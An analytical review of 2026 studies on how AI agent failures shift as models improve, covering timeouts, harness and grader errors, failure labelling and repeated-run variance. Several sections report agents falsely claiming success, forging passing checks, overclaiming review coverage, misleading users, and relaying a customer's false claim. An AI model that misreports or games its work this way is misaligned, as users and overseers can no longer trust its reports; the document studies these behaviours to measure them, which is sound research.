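*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. More than half of all failed runs ended because time ran out, and timeouts dominated the failures of the weakest agents. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in another harness, Terminus-2. Extending the limit to as much as 32 times the original closed that gap and shrank a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points, so most of the apparent difference in ability came from speed.

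Stronger models will often time out less on a benchmark with a time or step limit, and it matters whether the weaker models would have finished with more time. In *WORLDBENCH*, a higher step limit barely helped the weakest model. On Terminal-Bench, extra time helped a good deal, but many tasks stayed unsolved even after timeouts had nearly disappeared.

Lee and Brumley limit the number of steps rather than time or spending. A time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow that day, and a spending limit penalises one whose provider charges more. But the amount of work in a step also varies. In Hu and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.7-Max made about one tool call per step in a simple harness and nearly two in OpenCode, so the same step limit would allow more work in OpenCode.

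The hardware and software that serve a model can produce failures that look like the model's own. Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, ran models on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. One 7.1 GB model took up 51 GB because nobody had capped the amount of text it could hold in memory. In ordinary logs, its runs looked just like those of a model that was too slow. Providers of hosted models may change something without telling anyone, so *InfraBench* (2026) fixes the exact version of each model and excludes services that silently switch between models.

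### Harness effects don't follow model strength

It seems natural that weak models need a lot of guidance and strong ones need little. Cho tested this with six models, three versions of the harness's prompt and 24 small file-handling tasks. The short prompt gave little more than the task. The medium one added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could change, and the long one added more stages, success criteria and checks. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

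| Model | Short prompt | Medium prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 58 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88 | 75 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 96 | 88 |
| Gemma4:e2B | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5:2B | 0 | 58 | 4 |

With the short prompt, upgrading from the model in the bottom row to the one in the top row raises the pass rate from 0% to 96%, removing nearly all the failures. With the medium prompt, both models fail 10 of the 24 tasks, but in different ways. The smaller model makes seven edits to the wrong file, two format violations and one missing edit, while all ten of Gemini's failures are format violations. The same two models on the same tasks could therefore be an example of failures being removed or of failures moving elsewhere, depending on the prompt.

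Format violations, where the harness couldn't parse the model's reply, account for 25 of the 26 failures under the medium and long prompts by Gemini and Qwen3.5-122B, the two models Cho classes as frontier. The task text asks for the right format under all three prompts, so the longer ones don't introduce the rule. Cho suspects that the longer prompts' instructions to plan, check and report lead the model to wrap its answer in explanation. Gemini passed every task in the two most affected categories with the short prompt, so it evidently could do them.

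However, "capable models fail mainly on format" again describes format violations as a share of failures. The two weakest models, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen3.5:2B, committed 25 format violations under the longer prompts, the same number as the stronger pair in the same number of runs (26% of runs for each pair). The weaker pair also made 48 edits to the wrong file, while the stronger pair made none. On these figures, moving to the stronger models eliminated wrong-file edits but left the rate of format violations unchanged.

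Cho ran each task once per model and prompt, so a score of 58% has a 95% interval from 37% to 78%. Each tier above the small models also contains only one model. Format problems may be unusually common in Cho's test. *ProbeAgent*, which covers many kinds of agent task, attributed 1.9% of 940 failures to format and 3.1% to the harness, and classified the other 95% as substantive.

Other studies of harnesses also find no steady trend. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's advantage over a minimal harness in repairing bugs shrank from 6 points to 2.7 as the Qwen models improved. With the DeepSeek models, the advantage was small for the first, larger for the middle ones and only 0.6 points for the last. Only the latest models consistently benefited from OpenCode when writing a whole program from scratch. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a harness in which a second copy of the model reviews every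 step. This harness scored 1 and 4 points higher than one made of ordinary code with the two strongest models, and 1 and 12 points lower with the two weakest. By contrast, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that ready-made tools for operating a phone helped weaker models but gave stronger ones no consistent benefit.

These results may be compatible. Ready-made tools do some of the work for the model, which helps most when the model is bad at that work. But a reviewing model has to be good enough to review. With the weakest model in *Harness-Zero*, the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it looked at and made the results worse.

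Some harness problems are bugs. Bozoğlan and colleagues found five defects in the server behind their database agent. One made the server require a field in one tool and reject it in the related tool that assembled the report. Fixing all five, without changing the models or prompts, raised six models' scores by 6 to 21 points out of 30. Before the fixes, a stronger model that could work around the defects would have seemed to overcome a weakness in the other models, even though the server partly caused their failures.

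### When the grader is wrong

Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. If an agent fails 40% of all tasks, the bad tasks make up 3/40, or 7.5%, of its failures. If a stronger model brings the failure rate down to 6%, the bad tasks make up half of the failures. In that half, the agent may have done nothing wrong, so those runs could mislead anyone studying them to learn how good models go wrong.

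Runs that the grader wrongly marks as failed look like silent failures, because the agent finishes, reports success and leaves no error. Grader error alone can therefore make failures seem to become silent as models improve.

The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, in which at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for a task about supporting Python's type hints import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

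The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. (Epoch AI describes the benchmark's error rate as relatively low on one page, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its listing.) Even so, the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the best model at the time failed only 19.1% of the 500. If it failed all 82, they made up about 86% of its failures.

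Across successive model releases, a failure can disappear because the newer model has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

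Graders also pass bad work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review code changes from five models. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. A maintainer can reject working code for its style, so not all of these are failures, but any failures among them would be counted as successes when a series of models is compared by test results.

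Both kinds of error appear in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the description left out.

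How much such defects distort a comparison of weaker and stronger models depends on which tasks they affect. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points. Most rose, but the two weakest agents' scores fell. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve, whether or not the grader is faulty. The old version understated the improvement among the strongest agents, which gives some support to the view that stronger models simply fail less.

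New tasks need just as much checking. *ProbeAgent* generates tasks to diagnose agents, and in 565 of 1,451 rounds of construction its reviewing model found a shortcut that would earn a pass without the intended work. The automatic checks only confirmed that the reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed, so they did not test for these shortcuts.

### How far to trust a failure label

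Bozoğlan and colleagues sorted 2,100 failures of their database agent into four classes, using rules applied to its logs. The results depend on which rule comes first:

| Class | What happened | Time rule first | No-tool rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Used tools but never delivered a result | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Clock | Ran out of time or turns | 25.8% | 18.8% |
| Verification | Delivered a report that the server rejected | 20.7% | 20.7% |
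| Capability | Never used a tool | 17.3% | 24.3% |

The difference comes from runs that used no tool and also ran out of time, and so fit two definitions. If the time rule comes first, lack of capability is the smallest class. If the no-tool rule comes first, it is the second largest, and clock becomes the smallest. (Bozoğlan and colleagues' caption gives verification as the smallest in the second case, but their figures don't support that. They also count 231 overlapping runs in the text, while only 147 change class in the table. Moving all 231 would still leave clock the smallest.)

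They have a decent reason for putting time first. Of the 231 runs, 225 produced no text at all, which looks more like the memory problem than a model choosing not to act. But the other order would give a noticeably different answer to whether small models fail for lack of ability. Transport is the largest class in either order.

Two language models may label the same mistake differently. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two Gemini models classified mistakes into ten broad families and 88 finer categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.66 for the families but only 0.30 for the finer categories, so the paper bases its conclusions on the families. Even 0.66 doesn't show that the labels are right, because two Gemini models could make the same errors.

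Unreliable labels make failures seem to convert when they haven't. Suppose 50 tasks fail in the same way before and after an upgrade. If the judge gives two instances of the same failure the same label only 60% of the time, about 20 of the 50 will seem to have changed. Coarse labels, such as the broad "incomplete" category that *ProbeAgent* split up, can hide real conversions by giving different failures the same label.

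*ProbeAgent* derives its categories from the failures instead of choosing them in advance. It has a language model explain each failure, groups the explanations that seem to share a cause, and writes a description for each group. On 961 failures, the largest group has 11 members, compared with 264 in the largest of eight fixed categories. Two human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions they checked. But the number of groups depends heavily on the settings. Dropping a rule that keeps dissimilar failures apart reduced the number from 505 groups to 23, and one of those 23 groups held 650 of the 961 failures.

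For the same reason, we can't tell from the number of groups whether a stronger model has fewer ways to fail. *ProbeAgent* found 35 groups among 72 failures for GLM-5, and 6 groups among 11 failures for its successor, GLM-5.2. But the searches adapted to each model, and the paper says that these are not matched comparisons.

The paper's test of the explanations is more useful. For 119 of them, it built new tasks that kept the supposed cause and changed the details. In 40% of cases the error did not recur in any of the new tasks, and only 17% met the paper's standard for a recurring behaviour of the agent. Another 21% had too few new tasks to judge. An explanation that fits one failed run may be little help in predicting what the model will do next.

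A fixed list can also hide a failure mode that nobody expected. *Locating Hidden Failures* drew up its 88 categories before the judging began, partly from earlier research, and ten of them never occurred. Its researchers also examined the mistakes that fitted none of the categories, and found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. A judge forced to pick from the list would have put these cases under a familiar heading such as poor checking. The risk is greatest in a comparison of successively stronger models, because a list based on the weaker models' failures has no entry for a failure that only a stronger model produces.

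### The minimum design

A study that could tell removal from movement would need the following:

1. At least three models from one family, in fixed versions, ranked by something other than the tasks in the study. With only two, a rise followed by a fall is invisible.
2. The same harness for every model, and then a second, quite different harness for all of them. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) points out that leaderboards which vary only the model or only the harness leave their interaction unmeasured. *SpecPath* (2026) treats the prompts, tools, retry policy and budget as part of the agent, so these have to stay fixed too.
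3. A rerun with a higher limit for runs that hit the limit on time or steps.
4. A separate count of runs lost to infrastructure faults. *SpecPath* excludes these and reports how many there were. A run in which the agent itself causes the crash should stay in the study and be graded like any other, as *Accelerate Bench* does when an agent runs out of memory.
5. An audit of the tasks that the strongest model fails, and of a sample that it passes. Auditing only its failures would remove errors that count against it and keep those in its favour.
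6. Several runs of each task, a record of how far each run got, and each task's results under every model, so that readers can build the paired outcome table.
7. Labels from someone who doesn't know which model produced the run, with a stated order for overlapping definitions, a second labeller for a sample, and a category for failures that fit nowhere else.

Hu and colleagues tested the right models for this question in two harnesses, but they examined failure modes only in their strongest models. Cho labelled every failure but used one run per task and did not test a series of stronger models from the same family.

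In the airline example, such a study could show what happened to forbidden cancellations. If they become rarer in both harnesses, over all runs and also among runs that reach the point of deciding whether to cancel, and the affected tasks now pass, the upgrade removed them. If they become more common over all runs but the agent makes that decision no worse than before, the upgrade unmasked them, because more runs now reach the decision. If they become rarer in only one harness, the airline should find out which harness its own resembles before it attributes the improvement to the model.

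## Failures that end in a report of success

Many of the failures that remain after a model upgrade end with the agent reporting success. Researchers study these failures under several names, which cover four problems.

One such failure is the false success, such as the airline agent's invented refund. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) quotes a browser agent from a run that scored zero. The agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning and then called the tool that marks a task as done.

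A silently wrong state is incorrect data that an agent leaves behind without any tool returning an error, regardless of what the agent reports. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. If the agent accepts this time, the tool cancels the booking and the log shows no error.

An overclaimed report describes more work, or better results, than the agent's own records support, though the work itself may be fine. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added four to-do files to a project that already had six, then reported that pending to-dos had gone from 6 to 14.

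A corrupt success is a run that reaches the correct final state by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, give the example of an airline customer who wanted the refund from a flight change as a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, and the agent sent the money to a gift card without asking. The benchmark happened to expect the gift card, so the run got full marks. (The agent had also told the customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm.)

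These categories overlap, but benchmarks treat them differently. A program that compares databases counts a silently wrong state as a failure and a corrupt success as a pass. It ignores an overclaimed report unless the work is also wrong. A benchmark's failure rate can therefore fall sharply while corrupt successes and overclaimed reports stay as common.

### An earlier finding about chat models

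The idea that stronger models fail less visibly is older than most research on agents. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on subjects such as addition, anagrams and geography. It sorted their replies into correct, wrong and avoidant, where the model gave no real answer. The later models, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, were right more often and avoided far fewer questions, but they also gave wrong answers more often. People who checked the answers frequently accepted wrong ones as right.

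A plausible wrong answer is a silent failure, whereas an avoided question is easy to notice, so the rate of silent failure rose, not just its share of all failures. But the models answered single questions without tools, and in many of the comparisons size and training changed together, so either could have caused the rise. Later studies of agents have produced less uniform results.

### Two computer-use agents on the same tasks

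Kumar and colleagues ran a weaker and a stronger agent on the same 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, with the same virtual machines and the same 100-step limit. The weaker agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The stronger one was a pipeline built on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus.

| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3.7-plus pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks, of 361 | 248 | 71 |
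| Claims of success | 214 | 331 |
| False claims of success | 118 | 64 |
| False success, share of failures | 48% | 90% |
| False success, of all tasks | 33% | 18% |
| False claims, share of success claims | 55% | 19% |
| Declared failures | 142 | 0 |

With the stronger agent, false reports of success almost doubled as a share of failures, but their rate over all tasks nearly halved because the agent failed much less often. About a fifth of its claims of success were wrong, compared with more than half of the weaker agent's. In *SheetMind*, by contrast, the rate of silent failure stayed level or rose.

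The last row looks worse for the stronger agent. Its executor, the component that clicks and types, had a tool for declaring failure and never used it in about 9,100 calls. Kumar and colleagues conclude that capability "removed its willingness to report trouble". Two agents are weak evidence for that, and there are good reasons to doubt that the row measures willingness at all.

At least 12 of the weaker agent's 142 admissions of failure must have come on tasks that it solved, because only 130 of its failures lacked a claim of success. These were probably impossible tasks, where giving up is the right answer. The weaker agent also reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs, and the same number of its runs ended without a claim of success, so many of the "declared failures" may be runs that ran out of steps.

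The two agents also differ in design. UI-TARS is a single model, while the pipeline has a gate that checks whether a task is possible, followed by a planner and an executor. The gate correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks, and these refusals aren't counted as declared failures. The seven it missed all ended in a false claim of success. The executor receives only tasks that have passed the gate, each with a plan attached, which may lead it to treat them as possible. The design may therefore partly explain why the pipeline had no declared failures. The pipeline also accepts the executor's claims without checking them.

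Still, the executor's reasoning often showed signs of trouble. In 59 of the 71 failed runs, it contained phrases such as "not working" or "different approach". These phrases appeared an average of 25.6 times per failed run and 3.5 times per successful run, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. In one run, the executor wrote that it "should declare the task as infeasible", then called the tool for reporting success. Of the 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle.

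A long run is a warning that a reported success may be false. The stronger agent's claims of success were correct 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but 41% of the time when made after more than fifty.

### Forbidden changes at the airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* counts attempts to break the policy, so its measure doesn't rely on what the agent says. It ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench five times each with two OpenAI models, the cheap gpt-4o-mini and the much stronger gpt-5.2. With gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the wrong state with no sign of an error.

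The researchers then added four gates that check proposed changes to the database. One checks whether the policy allows a cancellation. The others check baggage changes, block any change to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before altering it. When a gate blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

| | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
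| Failures without gates, of 250 runs | 176 | 97 |
| Runs in which a gate fired, of 250 | 83 | 43 |
| Failures with gates, of 250 runs | 145 | 71 |

Runs with a blocked change fell by 48% from the weaker model to the stronger one, and failures fell by 45%. If forbidden changes were what remains once a model stops making cruder mistakes, runs with a blocked change should have fallen less than failures, but the two fell by about the same proportion.

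If 78% of gpt-4o-mini's 176 failures were silent, it had about 137 silent failures. The paper doesn't give a silent share for gpt-5.2, but that model had only 97 failures in total, so it had fewer silent failures than gpt-4o-mini even if all 97 were silent.

The gate counts are rough, however. The firings come from runs with gates and the original failures from runs without them, so firings can't be matched to failures run by run. A firing shows only that the agent attempted something the gate disallows, and the gate may be wrong. In an audit that pooled several sets of runs, all 161 of the cancellation gate's firings were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. If one model triggered the baggage gate much more than the other, the comparison would be inaccurate. The researchers repeated the gpt-4o-mini experiment with three times as many runs and got nearly the same improvement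 (12.3 percentage points against 12.4). They did not repeat the gpt-5.2 experiment, where the improvement was 10.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 20.8.

The gates removed 18% of gpt-4o-mini's failures and 27% of gpt-5.2's. Perhaps a stronger model is better at finding a permitted alternative after a gate blocks its first attempt. In one task, the gate blocked gpt-4o-mini repeatedly, and the model failed all five times. The gate still helped the airline by making a silent failure visible. In τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, gates brought no benefit.

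### Rules broken in runs that passed

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to read the transcript of each run that τ-bench had scored as a success and judge whether it contained violations. A run counted as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, acted consistently with what it said, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

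| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: passes, of all runs | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: corrupt successes, of all runs | 21% | 34% | 52% |
| Retail: corrupt, share of passes | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Airline: passes, of all runs | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: corrupt successes, of all runs | 16% | 18% | 31% |
| Airline: corrupt, share of passes | 27% | 38% | 78% |

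GPT-5 passed most often and had the fewest corrupt successes, by either measure. That favours the view that stronger models simply fail less, and suggests that benchmark scores understate GPT-5's lead. But a higher pass rate didn't always come with more clean passes. On the retail tasks, Mistral passed more often than Kimi, but 16% of its runs passed cleanly, compared with 27% of Kimi's.

The three models come from different companies, so they aren't successively stronger versions of one model, and GPT-5 judged its own runs. Human reviewers checked all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with about 95% of its verdicts. They didn't give the same review to the passing runs it had cleared, so their check would not show whether GPT-5 had missed problems in its own runs.

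Some violations also came from the benchmark. In one run, a simulated customer with a family emergency confirmed a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got the chance to book. The correct outcome in the benchmark was no change to the database, so the agent passed only because the conversation ended before it could book.

In one of GPT-5's corrupt successes, a customer with a delayed flight falsely said she was a Gold member. The agent looked her up and saw that her membership was "regular". It then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member and asked for an exception. A transfer is normally a visible and safe outcome, but here the agent passed a false claim to someone who would have had good reason to think the agent had checked it.

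### Reports that claim more than the agent did

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit to unfinished work when nothing stops them from finishing it. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job's files fitted within the amount of text that each model can handle at once, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The scoring was lenient, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

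The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either by explicitly claiming full coverage (52.8%) or by not disclosing the gap (27.5%). The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58% of the defects when they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% when they touched every file. They missed 77% when they admitted a gap, but their readers knew that more checking was needed.

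Two families of models allow a comparison by strength. Each is in order from weaker to stronger:

| Model | Incomplete reviews, of 100 | Misleading, share of incomplete | Misleading, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 83% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 95% | 56% |

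Smyth and colleagues find no effect of capability in either family on how often an incomplete review is misleading. The strongest model still gives users fewer misleading reports than the weakest, because it leaves fewer reviews incomplete. The absolute figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, since the researchers designed the jobs to demand thoroughness after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

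Changing the harness can have a similar effect to upgrading the model. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents or forbade it. The Claude and GPT models both covered every file more often with subagents. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models.

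The best figure for everyday work comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and checked each report's claims against records of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

Few of the false reports in their examples are outright inventions. In one example, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project). It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a different branch, in a contributor's own copy of the project, so the update never reached it. In another, an agent tested a repaired plugin against a stand-in for the real program and said that it should now start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

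Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents those that are hard to spot. Sorting out a disputed report took 4.3 more user messages on average, and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

Yang and colleagues don't compare models, so their study can't show whether upgrades make false reports of success rarer. They cite earlier research in which inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems in coding sessions. That share could grow even if inaccurate reports became rarer, as long as other problems declined faster.

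### Errors that the agent never noticed

An agent can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* makes tools fail on purpose to measure whether agents notice. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks over 1,920 trials. In most trials, the experiment introduced one fault: a call timed out, a tool disappeared, a parameter's name changed, or a call returned a plausible but wrong value.

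Agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded, so some of that 58.8% may not reflect real detection. Agents detected each of the three kinds of explicit error about 91% of the time, although the three require quite different responses. The paper concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

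The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the environment. Agents that received one reached the same state as in a separate fault-free run 60% of the time, compared with 63% for two fault-free runs. This is probably because agents often repeated the wrong value to the user without writing it anywhere. Such faults may therefore cause more wrong reports than wrong databases, and a benchmark that checks only the database would miss the wrong reports.

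The experiment also compared three models that reason at length before acting with siblings from the same families that don't. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action after a fault 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally well. These results bear on stronger models only if a reasoning version counts as an upgrade. The gap in noticing was clear only for the Qwen pair, and all six models are old or small by late-2026 standards. Asking agents to check every result made no difference in the one family tested with that instruction.

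### A strong model that admits most of its failures

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general decline in admissions of failure. Its agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug. To finish, an agent calls a tool with a report and a yes-or-no statement of whether it succeeded. A hidden program then checks where the objects are. Each combination of model and harness made 75 attempts.

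GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures (70%). Claude Opus 5 correctly reported 37% of its failures in the benchmark's own harness and 29% in Claude Code. Some of the gap between Astra and Opus comes from attempts that hit a limit before the agent could report anything. Among failed attempts that ended with a statement, Astra reported failure in 14 of 17 (82%), and Opus did so in 14 of 27 in one harness and 12 of 23 in the other (both 52%). The two overall Opus rates therefore differ because of how often the agent reached a final statement, and the harness seems to have had little effect on how often those statements reported failure. The gap between Astra and Opus is still large, though with so few failures some of it could be chance.

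The weaker models in the study show why a rise in false claims is sometimes real:

| Model | Harness | False claims of success, of 75 | Ended without a statement, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Benchmark's own | 1 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark's own | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark's own | 9 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 3 | 3 |

Opus 5 falsely reported success in 17% of attempts, compared with about 1% for Sonnet 5, which has the same developer and ran in the same harness. This is one of the few results that fit the strong form of the claim that failures move. The increase looks like unmasking, because Sonnet nearly always ran out of budget before it could claim anything. The rate fell from 12% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4% with GPT-6 Astra, although the harness also changed. Gemini 3.6 Flash made the most false claims of the nine combinations, 19 in 75 attempts, and had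 a success rate of 20%. As with file damage in *WORLDBENCH*, the problem was worst for a model of middling ability.

### Ability or training

Greater ability alone does not explain why agents stop admitting failure, because Astra, the most capable agent, did not admit it the least. Greater ability also leaves fewer failures to report and lets more runs reach the point where the agent makes a claim. The first effect lowers the rate of false success and the second raises it, which is probably why the rate rose from Sonnet to Opus on the robot tasks but fell from the weaker computer-use agent to the stronger one.

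Training seems a better explanation for what an agent says once it gets there. In Smyth and colleagues' study, strength made no consistent difference within a family, but 90% to 96% of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% to 83% for the Claude models. The executor in *CURA* sometimes wrote that a task was infeasible and then reported success, so in those runs the failure to admit it can't have come from a failure to notice. (Missed faults like those in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* are a different matter, and greater ability might well reduce them.)

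Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could cause overclaiming. First, the graders used in training may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing account of it. A model may then score lower when it admits a gap than when it hides one, and so learn to hide gaps. Second, the training tasks may be so easy that models finish nearly all of them. A model that reports success has then almost always done the work, so training doesn't teach it which of the two matters. Overclaiming would appear only later, on longer or more tedious tasks.

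The first of these has some direct support. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Training a model to report that a task is impossible may not teach it to report that it skipped some files.

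However, neither study varied the training while keeping the model otherwise the same, so the evidence that training matters is indirect. The form of the report could matter as well. The robot benchmark requires every agent that finishes to state whether it succeeded, while the file reviews end in free text, where it is easy to leave something out. The companies' ranking also reverses between the two. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports on the file reviews and the GPT-5.6 models had the highest, but on the robot tasks GPT-6 Astra admitted more of its failures. An airline couldn't rely on either ranking for its own agent. It would have to compare the agent's closing messages with its own database, before and after the upgrade.

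## Tasks that fail on some runs and not on others

A failure rate averages over tasks and repeated runs of each task, so an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same rate as one that fails different tasks every time.

Two measures separate these cases. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, and it comes from τ-bench. If p_t is an agent's chance of success on one run of task t, and the runs are independent, then over T tasks

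pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − p_t)^k]

pass^k = (1/T) Σ p_t^k.

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent can complete at all, and pass^k approaches the share that it never fails.

Suppose that model A always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. Its replacement, model B, has an 80% chance of solving any task on each try. The upgrade cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20%, but the expected number of tasks solved eight times in a row falls from 60 to about 17, because 0.8⁸ is about 0.168. B will almost certainly solve any given task at least once in eight tries, which is useful where a test can pick out the successful attempt. An airline using B for customer requests would also serve more customers on average. Its main loss would be the ability to say in advance which requests the agent will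 handle.

This example shows what is possible, but real upgrades are much less extreme. It also shows why comparing two models with one run per task can be misleading. If the airline tested model B twice on the 100 tasks, about 16 tasks would pass the first time and fail the second, and about 16 would do the reverse. Anyone who thought the second test used a new model would conclude that it had removed about 16 failures and introduced about 16 new ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that single-run scores vary by 2.2% to 6.0%, so a reported improvement of 2% or 3% may be due entirely to chance.

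### How many tasks have mixed results

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from conflicting records. Nearly every model ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each setting, for 53,100 runs in total. On average, 44.4% of attempts passed. Agents passed at least one of their three attempts at a task in 61.2% of cases, and all three in 28.2%.

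GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest score, passed 62.5% of its runs. It passed at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If it had the same chance of passing every task, those last two figures would have been 95% and 24%, so it is much closer to model A than to model B. It failed all three attempts on about a quarter of tasks and had mixed results on another quarter. The mixed tasks account for about a third of its failed runs.

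Some of these mixed results come from the grading. A language model judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and when it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six got both a pass and a fail. An attempt also passes only if it meets every criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts failed this way in the Codex harness, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw, so a failure that looks like a fixed habit of the model may go away in another harness.

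The proportion of mixed results is similar on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best agent solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times, so it had mixed results on about 27%.

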